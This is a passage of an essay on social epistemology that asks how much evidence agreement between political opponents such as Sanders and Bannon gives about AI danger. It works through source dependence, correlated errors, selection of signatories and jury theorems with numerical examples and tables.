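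Joshi argues that such questions are orthogonal, meaning that a position on one doesn't commit you to a position on any other. If liberals are right about all nine, conservatives must be wrong about all nine, which would be strange. When ordinary people take a difficult physics quiz, they give different wrong answers. Ignorance alone would therefore not explain why a camp was consistently wrong about guns, wages and policing, and it is hard to think of a psychological mechanism that would steer people away from the truth on such different subjects. More likely, social pressure or one-sided information shapes opinion in both camps. Joshi concludes that committed partisans should be less confident in their opinions. The argument is weaker against people who derive their views from one principle, as a libertarian or a Marxist might.

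In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden replied with a model in which finding yourself in a cluster should make you more confident. Some people in a large population think for themselves and have a better-than-even chance of being right about each question. The rest pick a leader at random and copy every answer. Suppose there are ten questions and independent thinkers have a 60% chance of being right on each. Only about 0.6% of them will get all ten right. But any particular set of answers with one mistake is rarer, at about 0.4%, and each set with more mistakes is even rarer. The correct set is therefore the most common one among independent thinkers, who cluster around it. All the other clusters consist of people copying a leader.

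In Hedden's model, someone at the core of either of two clusters has about a 50% chance of being right about everything. If the clusters disagree about a question, confidence in either answer should fall to about 50%. If they agree, confidence in their shared answer should rise almost to certainty. Applied to AI, the model would make agreement between opponents nearly conclusive evidence.

In the model, one of the clusters is guaranteed to have the truth, so whatever every cluster accepts must be true. That guarantee depends on assuming that many people judge each question independently and better than chance. The assumption may be reasonable for the minimum wage, but people judging a technology nobody has built yet may all be relying on the same films and forecasts. If those sources left each independent thinker with only a 40% chance of being right about AI, they would cluster around the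 wrong answer, and agreement between the clusters would be nearly conclusive evidence of an error. Hedden suspects that the model is unrealistic in many respects, and adds that the cluster with the truth need not be either of the two main American ones. Liberals and conservatives both accept seat belt laws, for instance, while libertarians tend to reject them.

Hedden also points out that the left and right already agree about a lot. Both think that slavery should be illegal, that people of different races should be free to marry, and that the United States should not launch a nuclear attack on Britain. This agreement gets little attention because a question that both camps answer the same way soon stops looking political. Agreement between left and right is therefore much more common than it seems, and most of it is probably correct. But these are easy questions, and the camps' success on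 them does little to predict how they will do on a hard one.

Joshi exempts people whose opinions cross the clusters from the challenge, since a person with five liberal opinions and four conservative ones has evidently not taken the whole set from a party. The exemption is narrow, as Joshi shows with Bill, who forms his political opinions by reading tea leaves and ends up with such a mixture. A Republican who wants AI development to slow down, when Trump does not, has probably not copied that opinion from the head of the party. That rules out one bad reason for holding it but leaves many others, such as having heard it on a podcast or having watched *The Terminator*.

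### Opposed on one axis, alike on another

The main weakness of the second premise is that people who differ in one respect may be alike in another. Lossau gives the example of a liberal and a conservative who agree about taxes. Their politics bias them in different directions, but if both are very wealthy, their wealth may explain why they agree.

This is a serious problem because political opinion may have more than one axis. Some of the researchers Joshi discusses find that Americans' economic opinions are only loosely related to their opinions on abortion and other religious issues. The exception is highly educated white people, whose opinions fit a single left-right axis much better. Politicians and columnists are mostly well educated, so they can easily mistake opposition on one axis for opposition on all of them.

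Sanders and Bannon both distrust powerful elites, and there is some evidence that this kind of suspicion is common at both ends of politics. *Conspiracy mentality and political orientation across 26 countries* (Imhoff et al., 2022) used data from more than 100,000 people to measure conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe that powerful groups secretly control events. It was stronger at the political extremes than in the centre, especially on the far right. This fits one part of the horseshoe hypothesis, the idea that the far left and the far right resemble each other more than either resembles the centre. It does not show that the two extremes are alike in general, and calling Sanders or Bannon an extremist would not make either a conspiracy theorist.

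Even if two camps are bitterly opposed on taxes, abortion and immigration, a shared distrust of elites could turn the reluctant camp into an eager one. In the invented example, the reluctant camp's warning was valuable because its false-alarm rate was only 5%. Suppose that distrust of technology billionaires raises that rate to 40%, and also raises the chance of a warning about a real danger from 40% to 60%. The camp's ratio drops from 8 to 1.5. The two camps' combined ratio is then about 1.7, which would raise a 10% estimate to 16%.

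Distrust does not always make people more alarmed about AI, though. Someone who thinks technology companies are ruthless and dishonest will readily believe that they exploit children or put people out of work, but may doubt their claims to be building a superintelligence, as the critics on the left who complain of "criti-hype" do. Shared distrust is therefore a good explanation for agreement about corporate power but a weaker one for agreement about loss of control. If companies have misled the public about their products before, distrusting them is also partly a response to evidence and not only a bias.

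Lossau advises looking for agreement among people who differ in as many irrelevant ways as possible. Attitudes to technology companies are one such difference, so a warning from an admirer of the industry would be stronger evidence than another from one of its opponents. Some warnings are harder to weigh because the people giving them have money at stake.

It also matters whether left and right ever leaned in opposite directions on AI. Surveys from before chatbots made AI a major political issue in 2023 give little sign that the American right was less worried than the left, even though free-market conservatives have an obvious motive to play down any danger that would justify regulation. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, found that support for developing AI was higher among people who were wealthy, educated, male or experienced with technology.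 In a 2021 Pew survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

Ideology did predict unease about AI in daily life, then, but Republicans were the more uneasy group, which counts against describing them in general as reluctant to worry. That unease is very different from fear of superintelligence, though, and the party's voters may have felt differently about regulation than its economists did. The reluctant group, if there is one, is probably a narrower set of free-market thinkers and technology enthusiasts, and Bannon has never belonged to it.

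## Copied opinions, common sources and chosen signatories

The argument from agreement also requires the camps to have drawn their opinion from separate sources. Neither Sanders nor Bannon is a computer scientist, so each must rely on other people for much of what he believes about AI, and they may rely on the same people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, illustrated the problem with a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. The disciples are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they always give the same answers, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically is no better evidence than hearing it from one.

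Goldman proved the point by splitting the likelihood ratio for two opinions into two factors. If *A* and *B* stand for the warnings of two people, the ratio for both is

*P(A | danger) / P(A | no danger) × P(B | A, danger) / P(B | A, no danger)*

Here *P(B | A, danger)* is the probability that B warns, given that A has warned and the danger is real. The left-hand fraction is the strength of A's warning as evidence on its own, and the right-hand fraction is what B's warning adds. A disciple always repeats the guru's warning, whether or not there is a danger, so the disciple's fraction is 1/1 and adds nothing. Someone who repeats 80% of the guru's true warnings and 80% of the false ones also adds nothing, because 0.8/0.8 is 1. B's warning adds evidence of danger only if B is more likely to join in a true warning than a false one.

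B's agreement with A can add evidence if B reached the same view without relying on A, as a second eyewitness does. It can also add evidence if B starts from A's reasons, thinks of objections that A never considered, and finds that the reasons still hold. Goldman concluded that a small group of reliable and independent people can outweigh a much larger group that takes its opinions from a few leaders.

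### Followers who check

Other philosophers thought Goldman had given followers' opinions too little weight. David Coady objected that people who cannot judge a claim may still be good judges of whom to trust, in which case a guru's large following is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the widely held principle that a completely dependent opinion adds no evidence.

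*Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) discusses Lackey's argument using the example of a logic exam. You are stuck on a problem, so you peek at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has written "no", while Beth and Chad have written "yes". The majority favours "yes", but you remember seeing Chad copy from Beth. Lackey argues that whether Chad's answer adds evidence depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer before writing it down, it is more likely to be right than Anna's unchecked one. If he only confirmed that Beth is good at logic, you have more evidence of Beth's reliability than of Anna's. Lackey agrees that Chad adds nothing if he copies blindly, but attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

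Barnett replied with a deliberately unrealistic case. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from the way it moves its head. Millions of other people judge by its strut instead. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When a chicken walks by, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male. An onlooker who knows this should think the two answers about equally likely. The millions are all rational and none has copied anyone, but their agreement is no more evidence than one person's answer, because an onlooker who knew one of their answers could have predicted the rest.

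According to Barnett, an opinion adds weight only to the extent that you could not have predicted it from the opinions you already have. This explains why a copied opinion can still add weight if the copier checks it. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad copies from her but catches half of her mistakes. You cannot be sure in advance that they will agree, because Beth may make a mistake and Chad may catch it. By Goldman's formula, his agreement raises your confidence in her answer from 83% to 91%. If he had worked alone and been as accurate as Beth, his agreement would have raised it to 96%.

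If Chad only vets Beth's ability and then copies her answer, his vetting is the only evidence he adds, and you would learn just as much if he approved of her and then missed the exam. An opinion can also be unpredictable without being useful. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. You can't predict his answer with certainty from hers, but if you already know hers, you learn only about the die roll from his.

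Barnett's test applies to individual opinions rather than people, since someone can think independently about one question and copy the answer to another. Kendal and Sanders evidently did not share a source on health care, but we can infer little from that about where either got his opinion of AI. The test also applies when one person persuades another. If Beth persuades Chad, his agreement is stronger evidence if a bad argument would probably have failed to convince him. A stubborn sceptic's conversion is therefore better evidence than an easily charmed person's, even if the same campaigner converted both.

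Relying partly on the same source is less damaging. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of this debate, illustrates Lackey's view with two experts who both base an opinion on one new book. Each has used their own expertise to assess it, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one. If a union economist and a free-market economist had each examined the same forecast of job losses and found it sound, their agreement would be some evidence that it was. It would be much weaker evidence if both had only read the headline.

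Barnett also describes a kind of dependence that makes agreement more valuable. Suppose that Beth and Chad are each still right five times out of six, but are contrarians who disagree as often as that accuracy allows. They agree two-thirds of the time, always on the right answer, so whatever they agree on is certain to be true. Barnett concedes that this is unrealistic, but thinks milder versions almost certainly occur, as when two people rarely make mistakes in the same area.

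Political opponents could be a mild version too. In the earlier example of two fairly reliable and independent camps, the joint ratio was 9. If hostility made them less likely to join each other's alarms, so that they agreed on 30% of real dangers instead of 36% and on 2% of imaginary ones instead of 4%, the ratio would rise to 15 and their agreement would be strong evidence. But their hostility would have to extend to AI, and the surveys from before 2023 give little sign that left and right had taken opposite sides on it.

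### The cost of copying

Two camps' warnings are conditionally independent if both of these equations hold:

*P(B | A, danger) = P(B | danger)*

*P(B | A, no danger) = P(B | no danger)*

Beth's and Chad's opinions can be correlated and still meet the condition. If they never communicate and each is right five times out of six, they will give the same answer 72% of the time because both tend to be right. The equations fail when something other than the truth influences both their answers. Copying is the obvious example, but Barnett also mentions a teacher who explains some topics well and others badly, so the whole class gets the same problems wrong without anyone cheating.

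John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent unless we have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. Goldman's view seems right for AI, where politicians of every kind depend on a fairly small number of specialists.

A little copying does a lot of damage. Suppose that with probability *q* the second camp repeats whatever the first one says, whether that is an alarm or silence, and that otherwise it judges for itself. The first camp sounds a true alarm 60% of the time. The second then joins in with probability *q* + 0.6(1 − *q*). For a false alarm, the corresponding figures are 20% and *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). The joint ratio is therefore

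*3 × (0.6 + 0.4q) / (0.2 + 0.8q)*

| Chance that the second camp copies | Both warn if the danger is real | Both warn if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 7% | 5.7 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 12% | 4.0 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 17% | 3.3 | 27% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |

One camp alone gives a ratio of 3, and an independent second camp raises it to 9. A 20% chance of copying removes more than half of that gain. Agreement between independent camps is valuable because they rarely raise the same false alarm. That chance of copying nearly doubles the frequency of joint false alarms, from 4% to 7%, while joint true alarms become only slightly more common.

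The same figures give a ratio of 4 for a reader who thinks, before hearing from either camp, that there is a 50% chance that one will copy the other. This is lower than 6, the average of 9 and 3, because camps that copy agree more often than camps that don't. Their agreement is therefore a sign that one may have copied.

### How many sources are there really?

Economists and statisticians have a simple formula for the same problem when there are many sources and each gives a numerical estimate. If *n* sources make errors that are correlated with one another by *r*, together they are worth

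*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and called them "remarkably low". The formula comes from comparing two averages. If each source's error has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *v/m*. The average of *n* correlated estimates has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

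| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten sources are worth 2.7 independent ones, and adding more sources can never bring the total above 3.3. Suppose each of ten sources gives the same reading, which on its own would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the sources were independent, their joint ratio would be 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 3 to the power of 2.7, or about 19.

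The formula assumes that every source is equally accurate, that none is biased, and that every pair has the same correlation. Clemen and Winkler concentrated on errors that follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. A senator's warning is not a numerical estimate and may well be biased, so the formula is only a rough guide to political agreement. Its main lesson, that hearing from more people who share a source makes little difference once a few of them have spoken, probably still applies.

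Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study they describe, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were equally correlated, the thirteen were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. But accurate forecasts are correlated partly because they follow the truth, so their errors may have been less correlated.

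In their own model, Broomell and Budescu assume that experts form opinions by weighing a set of clues, such as medical tests or past sales. The correlation between the clues is especially important, because experts who weigh them very differently will still agree if the clues all point the same way. A socialist and a conservative may put different weights on job losses and on the power of large companies, but if every forecast they read comes from the same few laboratories and institutes, their political differences will do little to make their errors independent.

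Broomell and Budescu also describe Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that adding an adviser who lowers the group's average correlation can be better than adding one who is individually more accurate. This is a good reason to consult a political opponent, if the opponent has read different sources.

### The people who did not sign

A petition can mislead even when its signatories formed their opinions separately, because it shows who signed but not who refused or was never asked. Suppose a campaign wants at least one well-known name from each camp. Each person it asks has a 60% chance of signing if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not, regardless of what the others do. The campaign publishes the names of those who sign, and the reader notices only that the list includes people from both camps.

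| People asked in each camp | Both camps appear if the danger is real | Both camps appear if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 4% | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 13% | 5.4 | 38% |
| 5 | 98% | 45% | 2.2 | 19% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 80% | 1.3 | 12% |

If the campaign asks one person in each camp, the chance of a joint warning about an imaginary danger is only 4%. If it asks ten in each, the chance rises to 80%, because there are many more possible pairs. The agreement is then almost worthless as evidence, even though no one has lied or copied.

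Learning how many people refused to sign can even reverse the evidence. Suppose the campaign asked five people in each camp. If only one in each signed, the ratio would be about 0.04, and a prior of 10% would fall to about 0.4%. If all ten signed, the ratio would be about 59,000. In either case, the campaign could truthfully announce that opponents had united. Real refusals are much less informative than these, since people also decline to sign because they are busy, dislike the wording or have to consider their employer.

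Journalists, as well as campaigns, select which agreements the public sees. They write about unlikely allies because they are unlikely, and seldom about the many pairs of opponents who still disagree. With enough politicians to choose from, someone can find a pair of opponents who support almost any cause. If each of 250 politicians on each side had an independent 2% chance of warning about a harmless technology, the chance that at least one on each side would do so is about 99%. The Future of Life Institute organised the assembly at which Sanders and Bannon spoke, and an organiser who wants to show a broad alliance has good reason to invite speakers from opposing sides.

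The signatures are still some evidence. Sanders and Bannon are among the best-known figures in their camps, and far fewer than 250 people are equally well known. Readers can also learn more from a long list than from the bare fact that both camps appear on it, especially if they can estimate how many people were invited. But a group's opinions are much easier to interpret when somebody chose the group before knowing what its members would say. Random-sample polls come close to this, as do roll-call votes, which record opponents as well as supporters. The available polls and the Senate's 99–1 vote avoid most of the selection problem, though neither measured belief in a catastrophe.

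### Do people make allowances?

Experiments suggest that people often recognise when opinions depend on one another but fail to adjust for it. As a result, many copied warnings together can do harm that correct discounting would mostly prevent.

Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 participants a medical case and a criminal one. In the medical case, a patient had a 10% chance of having a malignant tumour. Two doctors then diagnosed a malignant tumour, one a senior who was right 95% of the time and the other a novice who was right 80% of the time. The second doctor had read the first one's report in some versions and knew nothing about it in others. The criminal case had the same structure.

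When asked directly, participants rated the second report's dependence on the first, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 46 if the second investigator had read the first report and at 11 if not. But their final estimates of the probability of a tumour or of guilt were 84% and 87% respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The correct answer for independent reports is 89%. If the second investigator had merely copied the first, it would be 68% when the senior reported first and 31% when the novice did. The dependent version has no single correct answer because the scenarios did not specify how much the second investigator relied on the first, but participants made almost no allowance for the dependence they had reported.

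Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, found a similar gap with 465 participants. An investigator called Eric reported that a warehouse fire was arson. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had seen Eric's report, or from Jimmy, who had not. They generally preferred Jimmy, but his report did not change their opinion of the fire any more than Robert's did. The design may have hidden a real difference, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine not having seen it.

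There is some evidence that people do make allowance for shared sources. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, had 100 people read predictions by three economists that the stock market would crash within six months. The researchers then revealed that all three had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. Belief in a crash fell, and it fell further if the school had a poor reputation than if it had an excellent one. When three biologists predicted something already likely, that a salmon population would grow, belief fell only if the school had a poor reputation. People can evidently revise a belief when they learn that experts share a weakness. But a bad school is a reason to distrust even one economist, so this experiment is weaker evidence that people discount agreement because the experts share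 a source.

The results may depend on how simple the case is. Strittmatter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a plane crash in which participants valued independent reports when two investigators were equally reliable, but largely ignored dependence when one was more reliable than the other. Political warnings are more complicated than any of these scenarios. The public doesn't know how accurate Bannon is or which reports he has read, so people are likely to count dependent warnings more than once.

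### When opinions pass through other people

The correct adjustment can be hard to find even in principle. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, tried to calculate it with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which events influence others and tables giving the probabilities. The method works well in their example, where you think there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow and two friends both tell you to expect one. Your estimate should rise to 82% if they have seen different weather reports, but only to 76% if they have seen the same one.

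The method has a problem when a third friend, Danny, listens to Alex and Jessie and you hear only from Danny. To complete the network, you have to specify how likely Danny is to predict a storm when both, one or neither of them predicts one. Pilditch and colleagues chose 70%, 50% and 30%. With those numbers, Danny's prediction is equally strong evidence whether Alex and Jessie used one weather report or two, so the network no longer corrects for a shared source. They argue that the method cannot restore the correction, because the network only describes Danny's behavior and can't be used to work out how Danny should respond to the forecasts. You would have to put in the right adjustment yourself, which is what you wanted the network to calculate.

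The example somewhat overstates the problem. The two cases give equal results because, with the chosen numbers, each extra forecast of a storm raises Danny's probability by the same 20 points. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, the network would again give 82% for separate weather reports and 76% for a shared one. So a Bayesian network can correct for dependence behind a go-between, but only if you know how the go-between combines what other people say. Even then, the network can't show how the go-between should have combined it.

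In practice, people hardly ever know this. They also don't know who has talked to whom, and conversations run in loops that the standard networks cannot represent. Even in an idealised network whose members reason perfectly, separating the original evidence from its repetitions can take an impractical amount of computation. Exact figures such as the 5.7 for a 20% chance of copying show how quickly dependence weakens evidence, but nobody could calculate one for the actual alliance between Sanders and Bannon.

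Pilditch and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, passing on the details of a source along with the claim. If three neighbours tell you that someone saw a bear, you can't tell how many sightings there were, but if all three say that John saw it on Tuesday at 10 pm, you know to count only one. You can't do this when sources are unnamed, as in the notorious case of the reports about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. When Sanders names the poll or estimate behind a warning about AI, a reader can at least check whether a conservative giving the same warning is relying on the same source.

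## Whether more independent agreement is always better evidence

Agreement between two camps that form their opinions separately is evidence of danger only if they are more likely to warn when a danger is real than when it is not. This is the fourth premise of the argument from agreement, and Condorcet's jury theorem shows why it matters. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, all three are right 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and exactly two are right 28.8% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6), so the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. The majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, and with 101 such people it is right about 2% of the time.

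The theorem requires voters to be right more than half the time, which is slightly different from the standard we need for weighing warnings. The reluctant camp in the earlier example warned of only 40% of real dangers, so a majority vote among many camps like it would miss nearly every real danger. Yet a joint warning from two such camps had a likelihood ratio of 64, because they raised few false alarms. Agreement can also be evidence against a danger. If two independent camps each warned of 20% of real dangers and 30% of imaginary ones, their joint warning would have a likelihood ratio of 4/9 and would lower a prior of 10% to about 5%.

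Nobody has a long record of either camp's judgements about technologies like advanced AI, so we don't know how competent they are or how much their agreement should count as evidence. In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) argued that agreement on many philosophical questions is worth nothing as evidence, because we have no good reason to think that philosophers are right more often than not. Smith's main evidence is myside bias, the tendency to look for and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other finding that it does not. Each side was more convinced by the study that supported its own view. Later research found that intelligent people are just as prone to this bias.

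Smith thinks other disciplines are better protected than philosophy. Myside bias is also less of a worry when opponents agree, because it should have kept them apart, provided that they started on opposite sides. And agreement can be evidence even when we don't know how competent people are. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that both camps have the usual record, warning of 60% of real dangers and 20% of imaginary ones, and a 50% chance that both warn at random 40% of the time. The probability that both warn is then 26% if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. That ratio of 2.6 is still evidence, though far weaker than the 9 you would get if you were sure both had the usual record. The ratio drops to 1 if the alternative to the usual record is that both camps warn of 20% of real dangers and 60% of imaginary ones.

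### A proof that independence helps

Even if both camps are competent, more independence may not make their agreement better evidence. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, tried to prove that it does, other things being equal. Dellsén counts experts as autonomous to the extent that other experts' verdicts do not directly influence their own. A doctor who gives a second opinion, for example, may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and judge only from the symptoms and test results. Autonomous experts can still persuade one another with arguments, as long as each assesses the arguments instead of taking a colleague's word.

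Dellsén compares two groups of experts who all accept a hypothesis *H*. To measure dependence, he divides the probability that everyone in a group accepts *H* by the probability we would get from multiplying the members' individual probabilities together. The proof has two assumptions:

- If *H* is true, the two groups are equally likely to agree on it.
- Each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept *H*, whether or not it is true.

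By the second assumption, the more dependent group must be more likely to agree overall. Bayes' theorem then gives

*P(H | all accept) = P(H) × P(all accept | H) / P(all accept)*

By the first assumption, the numerator is the same for both groups. The denominator is larger for the dependent group, so *H* is less probable given that group's agreement than given the other group's.

The mathematics is correct, but a later reply to Dellsén showed that the result depends almost entirely on the first assumption. The dependent group agrees more often overall, so if it agrees no more often on truths, all its extra agreement must be on falsehoods, which makes it a worse guide. If we assume instead that the two groups are equally likely to agree on falsehoods, the dependent group becomes the better guide. Dellsén defended his assumption by arguing that a group that agrees on more truths might simply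 know more, which would make the comparison unfair. But a group might also agree on more truths because it agrees more often on everything.

The table applies this to two camps that each warn of 60% of real dangers and 20% of imaginary ones. The dependence column uses Dellsén's measure and a 10% prior.

| How the camps are related | Both warn if the danger is real | Both warn if it is not | Dependence | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
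|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 36% | 4% | 1.25 | 9 | 50% |
| They coincide more often on real dangers only | 50% | 4% | 1.5 | 12.5 | 58% |
| They coincide more often on false alarms only | 36% | 12% | 2.5 | 3 | 25% |
| They coincide more often on both | 50% | 12% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 32% |

The camps in the second row are more dependent than those in the first, yet their agreement is better evidence. The same could happen when two experts talk. Suppose each can rule out some rival explanations of a set of data but not all of them. Separately, neither would accept the true explanation. Both may accept it if they compare notes and check each other's reasoning, but blind copying would not have this benefit.

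So independence is valuable when it prevents shared mistakes. The reply to Dellsén suggests that it does this because varied critics catch more errors. An expert who accepts a claim on a colleague's word doesn't use their own knowledge, which might have led them to an objection. This explanation works only if the experts differ. Three macroeconomists from the Federal Reserve may judge a policy's effect on unemployment separately and still overlook the same flaw, which an experimental economist or a sociologist might notice.

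Critics also object to true claims, so variety improves the evidence only if it prevents a larger share of false agreements than of true ones. If extra scrutiny eliminated half of two camps' joint false alarms and a quarter of their joint true alarms, the ratio would rise from 9 to 13.5. If it eliminated half of each, the ratio would stay at 9. The critics therefore need to know something relevant to the claim. A socialist and a free-market economist may find different flaws in a forecast of job losses, but their disagreements about markets would not help them find a flaw in an argument that a machine will resist being switched off.

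### Easy and difficult questions

People can make the same mistake without talking to one another or copying anyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers can't communicate, but they all see the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they rely on the same theories about credit markets. Bad weather could also make their answers dependent if it gave them all headaches.

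Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore propose that votes should be independent once we fix both the correct answer and everything that influences more than one voter, such as shared evidence and shared theories. They call this combination "the problem". This assumption is more realistic, but it makes competence harder to establish, because people who are usually right may be usually wrong about a problem with misleading evidence.

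In their example, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right about 99% of the easy problems and 49% of the difficult ones, or 74% overall. The majority in a group of three is also right about 74% of the time, but this falls to about 71% in a group of 101 and about 51% in a group of 10,001. Asking one person is better than asking thousands because a very large group is almost certain to be right about an easy problem but almost certain to be wrong about a difficult one.

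Larger groups do better if voters face at least as many problems that they have a 51% chance of getting right as problems that they have a 49% chance of getting right, and likewise for 60% and 40%, and so on. But even then, a majority's reliability has a ceiling because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts". If 80% of problems are easy (each voter is more likely to be right than wrong) and the rest are difficult (each is more likely to be wrong than right), the majority's reliability approaches 80% as the group grows.

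Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, made a related point about courts and expert panels, whose members often rely on the same evidence. Suppose the published forecasts about AI are either alarming or reassuring, and are alarming 60% of the time if there is danger and 20% of the time if there is not. If every camp relies on those forecasts alone, no amount of agreement can produce a likelihood ratio above 3. The ratio can be higher only if some camp has evidence that the others lack, such as a union's records of which jobs its members have lost.

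### When everyone agrees

Unanimous agreement can become weaker evidence as more people join in, if there is any chance that a shared fault has made everyone's judgement useless. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Too good to be true* with identity parades, in which the police show a witness a suspect among several innocent people. They took their error rates from an experiment in which 52% of witnesses picked out the culprit when the culprit was present, and 80% picked someone when the culprit was absent. They therefore assumed that, with six people in the line, a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time.

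They then supposed that 1% of parades are faulty, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and that witnesses at a faulty parade pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from a 50% probability of guilt, confidence peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls. If only one parade in 10,000 is faulty, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Ten people with ordinary memories would very rarely all pick the same person at a fair parade, even if that person were guilty, so their unanimity suggests that the parade was faulty.

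Gunn and colleagues found the same idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin was a court that used 23 judges for most capital crimes, and according to the Talmud, it had to acquit a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. In a version of the model adapted to trials, this rule substantially reduces the risk of convicting an innocent person. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the exact figures are less reliable because judges discuss cases with one another.

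Political camps could be in the same position as the witnesses. Suppose there is a small chance of a scare so widespread that each camp has a 90% chance of warning whether or not the danger is real. Without such a scare, each camp independently warns of 60% of real dangers and 20% of imaginary ones. The table gives the likelihood ratio when every camp warns.

| Camps, all warning | No chance of a scare | 1% chance | 5% chance |
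|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 16.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If there is a 5% chance of a scare, unanimous agreement never becomes strong evidence. The evidence is strongest when three camps agree, and agreement among ten is almost no evidence. An alliance of unions, churches, conservatives and socialists is therefore not necessarily more convincing than agreement between two opponents.

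Some dissent can make the warning more convincing, because it suggests that people are still judging for themselves. In the same example, if nine of the ten camps warn, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 3. If eight warn, it is about 13. When Stokes rejects superintelligence, or critics on the left dismiss the alarm as hype, their dissent is some evidence against the danger, but it also makes it less likely that everyone has fallen for the same scare.

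These results depend on how bad the fault is. In the table, the camps cannot tell real dangers from imaginary ones at all during a scare. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test still works a little, confidence will dip as results accumulate and then recover. The chance of a scare is also unknown. A reader who puts it at 1% will regard the agreement of four camps as strong evidence, while a reader who puts it at 5% will not.

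### One source twice, or two sources once

Many philosophers of science accept the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, compares several models that test it. In the first, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, two favourable reports from one source can be better evidence than one report from each of two independent sources, because a source can look more reliable when its reports agree.

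In that model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which ignores the facts and gives a favourable report with some fixed probability. Suppose a source has a 10% chance of being reliable and a randomiser gives a favourable report 10% of the time. Two favourable reports from one source then have a likelihood ratio of 12.1, while one favourable report from each of two sources gives only 4.5. A randomiser would rarely give two favourable reports in a row, so the repetition is a good sign that the source is reliable, and in this model a reliable source is never wrong. With two sources, we have only one report from which to judge each one's reliability. The single source's advantage disappears with less extreme numbers. If both probabilities are 50%, one source gives a ratio of 5 and two sources give 9.

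François Claveau thought that unreliable instruments are more often stuck than random. In his basic model, an unreliable source always gives the same answer, like a broken gauge, so a second reading from it adds nothing. With the 10% figures, two reports from one source have a ratio of 2.1, against 4.5 for reports from two sources. Two independent sources always do better than one in this model. Barbara Osimani and Landes allowed reliable sources to make occasional mistakes and gave unreliable ones a bias towards favourable reports. In their model, as in the first model, one source is sometimes better than two.

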